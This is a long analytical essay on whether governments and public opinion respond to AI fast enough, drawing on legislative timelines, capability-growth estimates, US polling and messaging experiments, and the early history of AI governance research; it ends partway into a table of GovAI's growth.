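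Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the same interview, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington had tightened its controls on chip exports that week.

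The two countries took almost four years from ChatGPT's release to agree on a way to report incidents to each other, and they have not agreed to limit what either may build. But the United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown they needed one. The AI channel was agreed before any comparable crisis, which is a modest point in favour of the gradualists. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December, so the talks had at least sped up.

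### How far AI moves while governments act

A government's delay in months understates the problem if AI is improving exponentially. If a measure takes T months to take effect and AI's abilities double every d months, those abilities grow by a factor of 2^(T/d) in the meantime. Using time horizons, METR estimated in early 2025 that d was about seven months, and in November 2026 that it was about 3.6 months.

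| Interval | Length | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Omnibus, proposal to entry into force | 8 months | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| ChatGPT's release to the US executive order | 11 months | 3-fold | 8-fold |
| A two-year legislative process | 24 months | 11-fold | 100-fold |
| The proposed override of state laws | 36 months | 35-fold | 1,000-fold |
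| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 50-fold | 1,800-fold |

Suppose legislators start drafting a law when AI can do tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Two years later, AI could do 11-hour tasks if it improved at the older rate, or 100-hour tasks (two and a half working weeks) if it improved at the newer one. When the RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025, AI could do tasks of about an hour. By November 2026, that had risen to as much as 27 hours, and the act had still not taken effect.

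A government that wants its measure in force before horizons grow fourfold has 14 months at the older rate and about seven at the newer one. SB 53, counted from its own introduction, would have met the 14-month limit but not the seven-month one. Even the Omnibus would have narrowly missed the seven-month limit.

An old law may still be useful despite these numbers. Time horizons measure the length of tasks, and a tenfold longer horizon does not make a system ten times as dangerous. How much delay matters also depends on what a law contains. A rule that names particular abilities or model sizes can be out of date when it takes effect, whereas a duty to report serious incidents still makes sense when systems are far more capable. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of such duties, which is somewhat reassuring, but a report helps only if somebody has the power and time to act on it.

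### Whether governments responded as gradualists expected

As Matthew Barnett observed in 2023, governments began paying attention to AI before it caused a catastrophe. The record supports the gradualists on this important point. Some of the later laws also address the dangers that first worried AI safety researchers. SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it expressly includes models that evade their developer's control. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In 2017, few people in AI safety would have expected such laws before AI had done serious harm.

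A more pessimistic account is that governments respond too slowly and then undo what they have done. Biden's successor revoked his order, Newsom vetoed the stronger California bill, and Colorado and New York weakened their laws before testing them. These events have different causes, including a change of president, pressure from industry and reasonable concerns about bad drafting. But they all mean that lasting protection takes longer to arrive than the adoption dates suggest, because a measure that is revoked or loses its main provisions no longer protects anyone. If a law takes three years to pass and has a 60 percent chance of surviving the next two, counting it as a full success overstates the government's response.

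The Omnibus is weaker evidence for this account than it first appears, because the duties it postpones mostly concern discrimination, product safety and fundamental rights. The Council's list of changes includes no delay to the duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk. From August 2026, the Act also lets the Commission restrict a dangerous model or order its withdrawal from the market. The first serious use of this power against a leading developer would be a better test of Europe's response than the delay.

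The Omnibus fits better with the view that governments respond mainly to matters other than catastrophe. It postponed the high-risk duties, but it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect in December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the package. The harm is easy to understand, its victims are identifiable, and few politicians would defend the products. China's rules on chatbots and Colorado's law on discrimination also respond to harms that people could already see or easily imagine.

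As expected from the earlier argument about hidden dangers, governments respond to visible harms with quick, specific bans, but to the possibility of losing control over AI mostly with disclosure rules and talks. A gradual takeoff seems to have put AI safety on the agenda, but not yet to have produced many limits on the most dangerous systems. Governments have done more than the fast-takeoff picture allowed for, but not enough to support the case for relying on them.

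### Building the capacity to act in advance

*Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, proposes that governments prepare to make fast decisions about AI before they know what to decide. The proposal assumes that transformative AI may arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody knows how it will develop or how best to govern it. It also assumes that AI will eventually need some governance because of its military uses, and that the capacity to govern it takes a long time to build.

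Winter and Bullock reject two simpler approaches. The first, leaving AI to the market, relies on companies' fear of scandal. Competition can outweigh that fear, and the fear does little to reduce risks that fall on everyone else. The second, strict precaution, could push development into countries with weaker rules. It also gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it is a response to risks that people don't yet understand.

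Besides strong agencies and access to information, they want governments to protect whistleblowers, test models before release and share what they learn with allies. They want agencies to be able to update legal definitions without a new statute, which would reduce the delay caused by legislatures. They also recommend voluntary standards to prevent model theft. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

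The record strongly supports the assumption about long lead times. The encryption case also shows how well preparation can work, because officials had standards and deadlines ready when the warning came. But that threat was easier to prepare for than superintelligence. Mathematicians had known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break common forms of encryption, so the standards agency knew what it was preparing for. Nobody can yet specify in the same detail what would make a superintelligent system safe.

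Governments can also lose capacity. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order, the kind of measure Winter and Bullock recommend, lasted less than 15 months. A statute would make such powers more durable, but passing one means waiting for the slow process they are supposed to shorten. Winter and Bullock also advise avoiding heavy regulation until the need is clear, which is risky when the response window is short. If clear evidence arrives only a few months before outside action stops helping, a well-staffed agency may know what to do but lack the legal power to do it. The proposal works best if legislators grant some emergency powers in advance and set out when an agency may use them.

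A broader criticism is that the usual methods of governing technology require more time than rapid AI development allows. *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from ASU's Future of Being Human initiative, tests these methods against the *AI 2027* scenario. An OpenAI research tool drafted the report, and the initiative's director, Andrew Maynard, edited it. Responsible innovation normally asks developers and officials to anticipate effects, include the people affected, question their own assumptions and change course as they learn. The report argues that this requires openness and time to think, which are scarce when laboratories keep their advances secret and AI abilities jump every month. It recommends stronger measures, such as international limits on computing power, an inspection agency and automatic shutdowns for systems that exceed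 set limits.

The criticism is convincing for consultations that begin after each new model appears, because the next model may arrive before they finish, but less so for consultations held in advance. The competition behind the new encryption standards was open, international and slow, and it gave officials something to recommend in December 2026. Replacing a slow domestic process with a treaty would not by itself save time, because the stronger measures in the report would also need years of negotiation. The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talk and to set up a channel for incidents.

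## What surveys and experiments show about public opinion

Voters could push governments to act on AI faster than they have so far, if visible AI makes people concerned and governments act on that concern. American pollsters have asked about AI often enough since 2018 to test the first condition fairly well. The second is much harder to test, because politicians and voters often react to the same events.

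### Opinion before ChatGPT

The most useful baseline is a survey from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang and Dafoe of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, examined what Americans thought about 13 problems that AI might pose for governments, and which institutions they trusted to manage AI. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected a sample of 2,000 that resembled the country in age, gender, race, education, religion and politics.

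Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reported that 41 percent of people supported developing AI, 22 percent opposed it, and 37 percent took neither side. People most trusted university researchers to build it, at 50 percent, followed by the US military at 49 percent.

Yet 82 percent of the Americans surveyed agreed that AI or robots should be carefully managed. The question came from a 2017 European Union poll that had asked about robots and AI together, and Europeans had given similar answers. In the American survey, researchers randomly assigned respondents different versions of the statement to check whether the answer depended on the word "robots", according to *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the full report.

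Zhang and Dafoe also asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent thought there was a 54 percent chance of such machines by 2028. About 34 percent expected the result to be bad for humanity, including 12 percent who expected it to be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction, while 26 percent expected it to be good. But probably few respondents had thought about the question before, and Congress was under no pressure to act.

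People had broadly agreed for years that AI needs careful management, so that agreement cannot explain why governments began to act in 2023. If visible AI made a difference, it must have made people more worried or made them care more about a view they already held.

### Repeated polls since 2021

Asking the same question repeatedly gives better evidence of change than comparing different polls. Pew Research Center (2026) asks American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It varies the order of the first two answers. The latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

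| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and the summer of 2023. General pessimism does not explain this increase. AP-NORC (2026), a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, has long asked whether the country is heading in the wrong direction. The share who thought so rose only three points, from 71 percent in early December 2022 to 74 percent in August 2023, while concern about AI rose 14 points.

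This is good evidence for the gradualist premise that people notice AI and become worried well before it causes a catastrophe. But concern has hardly changed since. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the length of tasks that AI could complete grew several-fold, while concern rose by only two points, which could be sampling error. People seem to have reacted more to the arrival of a new kind of product than to its later gains in capability. These figures don't support the expectation that each advance in AI will raise public concern a little further.

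The question may miss some of the change, though. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 would give the same answer in both years. It is also about AI in daily life, which suggests chatbots and automated customer service more than superintelligence. Pew Research Center found that worry about job losses was still rising in 2026. Its *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows that young adults have become less excited and more concerned, even though the national average for concern is flat.

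Gallup's joint surveys with Bentley University, a business school in Massachusetts, found a different trend. Attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. These surveys ask about AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and how far people trust businesses to use it. The two series do not contradict each other, because someone can become more comfortable with a company's use of AI and remain uneasy about AI in general, but either series alone gives too simple a picture. Both point to growing scepticism in 2026 among young people, who are also among the heaviest users, so familiarity does not seem to be reassuring them.

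In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

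It matters who pays for these polls, because a sponsor with a cause can choose the questions. The Associated Press and NORC fund their own. The Pew Research Center is funded mainly by its parent organisation, the Pew Charitable Trusts (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Neither pollster campaigns for or against AI regulation. Gallup has also worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a group that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. Gallup reported that majorities in that research favoured government regulation and independent expert testing, and that Americans also wanted the country to advance in AI. Support for regulation is more convincing when a sponsor with this outlook finds it too.

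Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warns that polling is becoming less reliable because of fake respondents and "synthetic" surveys, in which AI produces the answers. The danger is greater for cheap online polls that anyone can join than for Pew and AP-NORC, which recruit their panels by random sampling. All these figures are also American. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from before ChatGPT and found that people in East Asia trusted AI more than people elsewhere did, so American opinion is a poor guide to how much pressure the Chinese government feels.

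### Agreement and salience

Agreement is the share of people who take a given side in a poll, while salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with everything else they care about. Agreement on AI regulation is very high. A September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults found that 86 percent favoured independent safety standards even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in which majorities across party lines thought the government had not done enough to regulate AI.

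The Quinnipiac question is better than most because it mentions a trade-off. Many polls measure only whether people consider something important, and people can say that about safety, jobs, innovation and the environment without giving anything up. But most people would not notice any loss from slower development, so a question about higher prices or a smaller pension fund would be a harder test.

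Estimates of salience depend heavily on how pollsters ask about it, as the main figures from 2026 show.

| Pollster and month | What people had to do | AI | Highest-ranked alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July | Name, in their own words, the one issue they most want candidates to discuss | Under 4% | Economic issues, 29% |
| AP-NORC, October | Say which issues are among the most important to their vote | 35% | The economy, 85% |
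| AP-NORC, October | Say what should be a high priority for the next Congress | About 40%, for new AI laws | Lowering the cost of living, about 80% |
| Fox News, May | Say how urgent it is for the federal government to address AI regulation | 77% extremely or very urgent | None offered |

Open-ended questions are the most demanding test of public concern about AI, because they don't prompt people to think of it. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which AI was not among the topics that at least 4 percent of registered voters named. At the other extreme, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a poll that asked about AI regulation by itself, and 40 percent of voters called it extremely urgent. Both results can be accurate, because most people want something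 done about AI when asked, but few bring it up themselves.

Politicians planning a campaign have more reason to look at figures of the first kind, while campaigners usually quote the second. The AP-NORC results fall between the two and are less discouraging than AI's low rank suggests. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about as many voters wanted Congress to give high priority to AI laws as to investigating the Trump administration, which Democratic leaders had already promised to do. Only about two in ten gave the same priority to supporting the president's agenda.

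Other surveys before the November election found much the same leading issues. Pew found that 84 percent of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's ranking (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*).

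A low-ranking issue can still decide an election if the voters who care about it mostly want the same thing. Suppose 3 percent of voters choose a candidate solely because of AI, and two thirds of them back the candidate with the stricter position. That candidate's margin improves by one percentage point. If 40 percent of voters choose solely because of the economy and split 51 to 49, the winner of that group gains only 0.8 points. Small groups of determined voters have influenced American policy on guns and abortion in this way.

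For this to work, however, candidates must differ on AI and voters must know it. Daniller's team found in July 2026 that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI, the highest share for any of 12 policy areas. The next highest was 33 percent, for the budget deficit. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. A voter who wants stricter rules therefore has little reason to choose one party over the other on that basis. This also means that either party could still win voters' trust on AI, and that AI safety has so far not become partisan like climate policy in the United States, where people's views depend largely on their party.

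Data-centre construction is the AI issue with the clearest local stakes. Quinnipiac found that 72 percent of adults opposed a data centre in their own community and 21 percent supported one. In Gallup's October survey, 30 percent of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the past year.

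Gradualists expected visible AI to create political pressure, and data centres have done so. But people who object to a data centre nearby are worried about electricity bills, water, noise or land. A politician can satisfy them by moving the project to another county, without reducing the risk of losing control over AI.

### Whether articles and messages change minds

Researchers can test whether public communication works by running an experiment in which they choose who reads what. Polls can't show this, because people who have read about extinction risk may already have been worried before they read about it.

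The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, ran some of the earliest tests in 2023. It surveyed people online before and after they read an article or watched a video about extinction risk from AI, and found that their awareness of the risk rose. One of the articles, by Yudkowsky in TIME magazine, called for a worldwide halt to the largest training runs.

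The result is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. People who have just read that AI may kill everyone will naturally think of AI when a survey asks what could cause human extinction. They may also guess what the researchers hope to hear. To learn whether the article changed their minds, researchers would have to ask them again weeks later and compare them with similar people who had read something else. The organisation also has an interest in the answer, since its work depends on such articles being effective.

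Experiments that compare messages also need large samples, because the differences are likely to be small. If about half of people support a policy, an experiment needs roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference between two messages. With 100 readers per message, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. A campaign that tests a dozen slogans on small groups and picks the top scorer will therefore often pick one that scored highest by chance.

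Critics of existential-risk campaigns worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. In all conditions, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

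This experiment is the best available evidence on the question because it used random assignment and a large sample. It should reassure campaigners who fear that warning about extinction must draw attention away from other causes. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a committee that spends a month on catastrophic risk has a month less for discrimination, whereas a person answering a survey can raise one rating without lowering another. Talk of extinction could therefore crowd out other concerns in hearings, newspaper space or research grants even if it doesn't do so in public opinion.

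The experiment also bears on what campaigners should emphasise. If people worry mainly about immediate harms, a campaign about jobs or children's safety will reach more of them, as the success of bans on sexual deepfakes suggests. Campaigners who care chiefly about extinction may then have to choose between a popular message that leads to laws that don't address it and a message too unpopular to lead to any law, unless they can find measures that reduce both immediate harms and the risk of extinction. Independent testing of the most powerful models might be one, since the same testers could look for several kinds of danger.

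### Whether opinion moves policy

Political scientists disagree about how much governments follow public opinion. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with what rich and average citizens wanted. After accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organised interest groups, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics replied that rich and average Americans want the same thing on most issues, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes influenced policy. They could disagree sharply about AI, however, because some of the richest people and companies in the country have a large stake in fast development.

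An experiment by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gives more reason for hope. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), they surveyed constituents across New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a randomly chosen half of the state's 70 representatives. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Evidently, some legislators want to follow public opinion but don't know what it is. If this holds for AI, a reliable poll of one district might influence its legislator more than another national survey would. But a state spending vote is a modest test, because no industry was spending heavily on the other side.

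Legislators' staff do not think AI matters much to voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April 2026. Only 6 percent placed AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to Americans in the midterms, while 93 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff gave nearly the same answer. Responses to Pew's open question suggest that they were broadly right about AI's low priority among voters. A politician who shares the staff's view can expect to lose few votes by ignoring the majority view on AI.

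Polls played a visible part in the fight over SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, but did not settle it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 59 to 70 percent support among Californians in three polls. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in support and 46 percent against. Most people had never heard of the bill, so respondents were reacting to the description given by each poll's sponsor. The governor could therefore have cited a poll to justify either signing or vetoing it.

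The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove the ban on state AI laws looks more like a response to the public, given the margin and voters' dislike of the ban. Public opinion made the vote safe for senators, but the record does not show that it would have been enough by itself. Senators were also hearing from people with more direct influence over them. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against the ban, and states had their own powers to protect.

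The timing of events also does not show whether public concern led the government to act. Public concern jumped in the first half of 2023, and Biden's executive order followed in October. But officials had seen ChatGPT too, and scientists and executives were warning them in person. The public's reaction and the government's may have had the same cause.

From 2023 to 2026, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50 and 52 percent, but federal policy changed sharply when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. An election decided mainly by other issues thus changed AI policy more than public opinion about AI did. In September 2026, Ortutay and Sanders report, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. He still resisted a slowdown because he said it would give China an advantage. By then, even some heads of leading AI companies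 were calling for a slower pace so that regulation could catch up.

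## AI governance research before language models became widely known

Scholars set up the first research groups on AI governance about six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the public reaction to ChatGPT cannot explain why the field began. The founders wrote at length about why governance mattered, and they mostly gave reasons other than an expectation of gradual takeoff. That expectation could still have influenced them, because Hanson had argued for something like gradual takeoff since 2008.

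### From Yale to Oxford and Washington

The first group was the Global Politics of AI Research Group, formed in 2016 at Yale, where the political scientist Allan Dafoe was then an assistant professor. The Governance of AI Program followed in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked. In 2018 Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the same institute. GovAI left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, remained its legal sponsor until 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

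The groups working on AI governance were small. In the 2018 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe counted "almost a dozen of us". GovAI, whose funders that year included Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute, described the field as being in its infancy. By 2020 GovAI had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates, who published two major reports and 15 academic papers that year.

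The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT, with a grant of $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. The grant was one of the largest early funding commitments to AI policy. It averaged $11 million a year, almost twice what GovAI spent in 2024.

However, CSET's budget is a poor measure of how many people worried about superintelligence. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, a post from January 2022, guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance because of its very long-term effects. One reader added that very few people at CSET worked on it for that reason. CSET's researchers studied technology and national security more broadly, including the supply chain for computer chips.

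Early work in AI governance was mostly research, though a few organisations tried to influence policy, for example by commenting on the EU's draft AI Act or urging the British government to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. A commenter on the January 2022 post doubted that any idea in the field had yet gone all the way from strategy research to implementation. A later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, still found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

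### Governance for a fast takeoff

In one of the field's first papers, whose first version dates from 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assume a rapid transition to cheap machines that can replace almost all human labour, plausibly followed by an intelligence explosion. They ask what governments should do if this happens, but do not argue that it is likely. Nor did they think it was necessarily close. In another version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, they wrote only that superintelligence could plausibly arrive in the coming decades or century.

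They call their method a "vector field" because it concerns the direction in which policy should move from many different starting points. If someone now gives economic equality a weight of X, then f(X) is the weight that same person should give it if superintelligence is coming. When f shifts most people's priorities in the same direction, people who disagree about politics can still agree on the change.

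Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn favor work on governance partly because the transition to advanced AI could be rapid. Countries usually need years or decades to design and adopt good international rules, and a rapid transition could upset existing agreements before new ones are ready. The three researchers therefore want governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and to set up global arrangements much faster than treaty negotiations allow. In the model of response window and institutional lag, these abilities would shorten the lag in case the window is short.

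They also argue for early agreement whatever the speed of takeoff. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and most people would rather be sure of a modest share of the gains than take a small chance of getting everything. An agreement to share the gains therefore works like insurance. Countries have most reason to sign while they are still uncertain who will win, because a country that is clearly ahead has less to gain from insurance.

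In one of the paper's examples, giving everyone in the world $40,000 a year with 5 percent of global output would require the economy to grow 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings. Output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century. At that rate, this growth would take about two centuries. Hanson has suggested that after human-level AI, the economy might double every year or even every month, so six doublings would take between six months and six years. At the faster end, governments would have to agree on how to share the gains before takeoff began.

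This paper fits poorly with the theory that people turned to governance because they came to expect a gradual takeoff. Bostrom was helping to start the field of AI governance even though he thought a slow takeoff unlikely. The paper also weakens Alexander's inference that a team expecting a fast takeoff can ignore governments, because someone who expects governments to have almost no time to react might conclude that governments should prepare beforehand.

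### Dafoe's research agenda

The founding document with the most to say about takeoff is a research agenda that Dafoe drafted in July 2017 and released in August 2018. It opens by calling AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes many parts of society at once, as steam power and electricity did. Yet Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, concentrates on extreme risks, and lists four:

- AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make dictatorships very hard to overthrow.
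- New military abilities could tempt a great power to attack first, or make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage.
- Superhuman systems that do not share human values could cause extinction or another permanent loss.
- Competition could force countries and companies to give up what they value, one step at a time, to keep up with their rivals.

Rivalry directly causes the second and fourth risks on this list, and Dafoe thought the third was probably much greater if laboratories and countries were racing. He described international security as potentially the most important part of AI politics. His other early statements also focused mainly on rivalry. In a 2017 talk in Boston, he said that superhuman AI would probably arrive within several decades and could destabilise international politics. CISAC's summary of his Stanford talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, mentions an international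 arms race and an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

Dafoe's agenda treated takeoff speed as an open question and put it first among the technical topics because the answer would affect much of the later research. If most important abilities arrive in one sudden burst, there is little point in studying the order in which they will appear. Dafoe wrote that this could happen if one general ability unlocked many others, as deep learning had done for image recognition and translation, or through a compute overhang or AI's own contribution to AI research. But he noted that technological progress is usually gradual, uneven and spread across many places. He cited Yudkowsky and Bostrom for rapid progress and Hanson and Christiano against it.

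Dafoe briefly made the gradualist argument that changes spread over decades would be easier to anticipate and govern. But he motivated the field with a much faster scenario, in which a leading laboratory concludes that a big push could produce superhuman abilities in strategically important areas within 6 to 24 months. Nobody in the scenario knows which abilities will come first or how to make them safe. Dafoe defined the governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of AI.

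The length of takeoff would still matter for safety. Dafoe wrote that if preventing catastrophe adds only 1 to 10 percent to the cost of building a system, governance may need few radical changes. If it adds 10 to 100 percent, the result depends on whether developers have good reasons to pay. Optimistically, a few accidents could give them those reasons by leading to lawsuits, consumer pressure and regulation. He noted that this works only if recoverable accidents are likely to happen before an unrecoverable one. In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems have more time to cause recoverable accidents.

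The agenda also discusses public opinion, using the example of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, launched by the Soviet Union in 1957. American intelligence agencies already knew of Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower tried to persuade the public that Sputnik did not matter much, but public alarm still changed American technology policy within months. Dafoe inferred that the public does not simply follow elites' reactions, and he wanted researchers to anticipate what might set off a similar reaction to AI. But he thought questions about domestic politics and public opinion were generally less relevant if AGI was less than ten years away. Many people in AI safety later did the opposite of what this implies, and began appealing to the public just as they were coming to expect AGI sooner.

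### A broader view of the risk

By 2019 Dafoe was putting more weight on the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), a set of slides from January of that year, describes general-purpose technologies as fundamentally transforming economic, social and military processes. He developed the idea in a September 2020 essay on how governance research could have an effect.

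*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) compares three perspectives on AI. The superintelligence perspective focuses on one or a few systems far more capable than people, and is most useful if takeoff is fast. The ecology perspective focuses on many kinds of AI system interacting with people and each other, with no single moment at which machines take over. The general-purpose technology perspective includes ordinary AI, which could still weaken nuclear deterrence, increase inequality or help a government repress its people.

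The last two perspectives draw attention to structural risks, harms that arise from how a technology changes society even when nobody behaves recklessly. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change. No single person could have prevented these by being more careful. Reducing such risks falls more to institutions than to the engineers of any particular system.

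Here Dafoe comes closest to arguing that gradual takeoff makes governments matter. He wrote that helping the few groups likely to build a dominant AI system makes more sense the more someone expects rapid self-improvement to begin soon and give one system a decisive advantage. Existing social systems matter more, in his view, as someone's concern shifts toward risk from ordinary AI spreading through society. But takeoff speed is only part of this contrast, since a person could expect a sudden takeoff in 2050 and still worry about AI causing a nuclear war in 2030. Dafoe was unsure which of the three perspectives would prove most useful and recommended work on all of them.

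*The longtermist AI governance landscape* similarly argues that if AI improves in sudden jumps, only a few organisations will probably matter, and governance should concentrate on them. Takeoff speed would then affect whom to influence, but governance would still be useful in a sudden takeoff.

Dafoe's essay also explains why a field that hoped to affect policy produced so much research. He thought any detailed plan for international control of AI written many years in advance was almost certain to fail, but that writing one could still teach people what they would need to know. He guessed that about 80 percent of the value of governance research came from benefits other than its findings, such as training experts, building their reputations and putting them in contact with decision-makers.

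His example was nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race. But the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details that Wells could not have known, including Soviet espionage, American public opinion and the personalities of a few officials. People with relevant knowledge had to be available and trusted when the decisions came, which is a reason to prepare under either kind of takeoff.

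### Doubt about whether a policy would help

In late 2020, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, explained the funder's priorities. The funder aimed to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", which Muehlhauser defined as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such software would not have to be AGI or superintelligence. In one unlikely example, quite limited AI systems in American and Russian nuclear command accidentally cause a large war. Muehlhauser made no argument based on takeoff speed.

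As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its 27,000 nuclear weapons. The study impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose law created the Nunn-Lugar programme. By 2013 the programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy hoped some of its own grants might eventually have a similar effect.

It was hard to know which policies to support. Muehlhauser wrote that stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics more cooperative by raising economic growth, or might leave too little time for safety work. Nobody knew whether succeeding in either effort would do good or harm, a problem Muehlhauser called "sign uncertainty".

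Suppose, for illustration, that a policy has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is 2. If researchers could first find out which it would do, and advocates pushed for it only if it would help, the expected value would be 6. But if waiting for the answer halved the chance that the policy could still make a difference, the expected value would fall to 3. If waiting cut that chance to a quarter, it would fall to 1.5, which is worse than acting at once. Doubt about whether a policy would help is therefore a stronger reason to do research first when people expect to have many years than when they expect to have few.

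Open Philanthropy funded research on which policies would help, training for people entering the field, and advice to governments, including through CSET. It also supported some advocacy, for goals it had come to think were beneficial, such as better methods for checking that advanced AI systems are reliable. Muehlhauser singled out competition between great powers as a subject on which governments needed better advice. CSET specialised in that subject, so the grant to CSET fits an argument based on great-power rivalry better than one based on takeoff speed.

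### How much the field grew

GovAI's own figures give the clearest comparison between the early field and the later one, though they cover only one organisation. The most recent figures are in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | People at GovAI | Fellowship applications | Spending |
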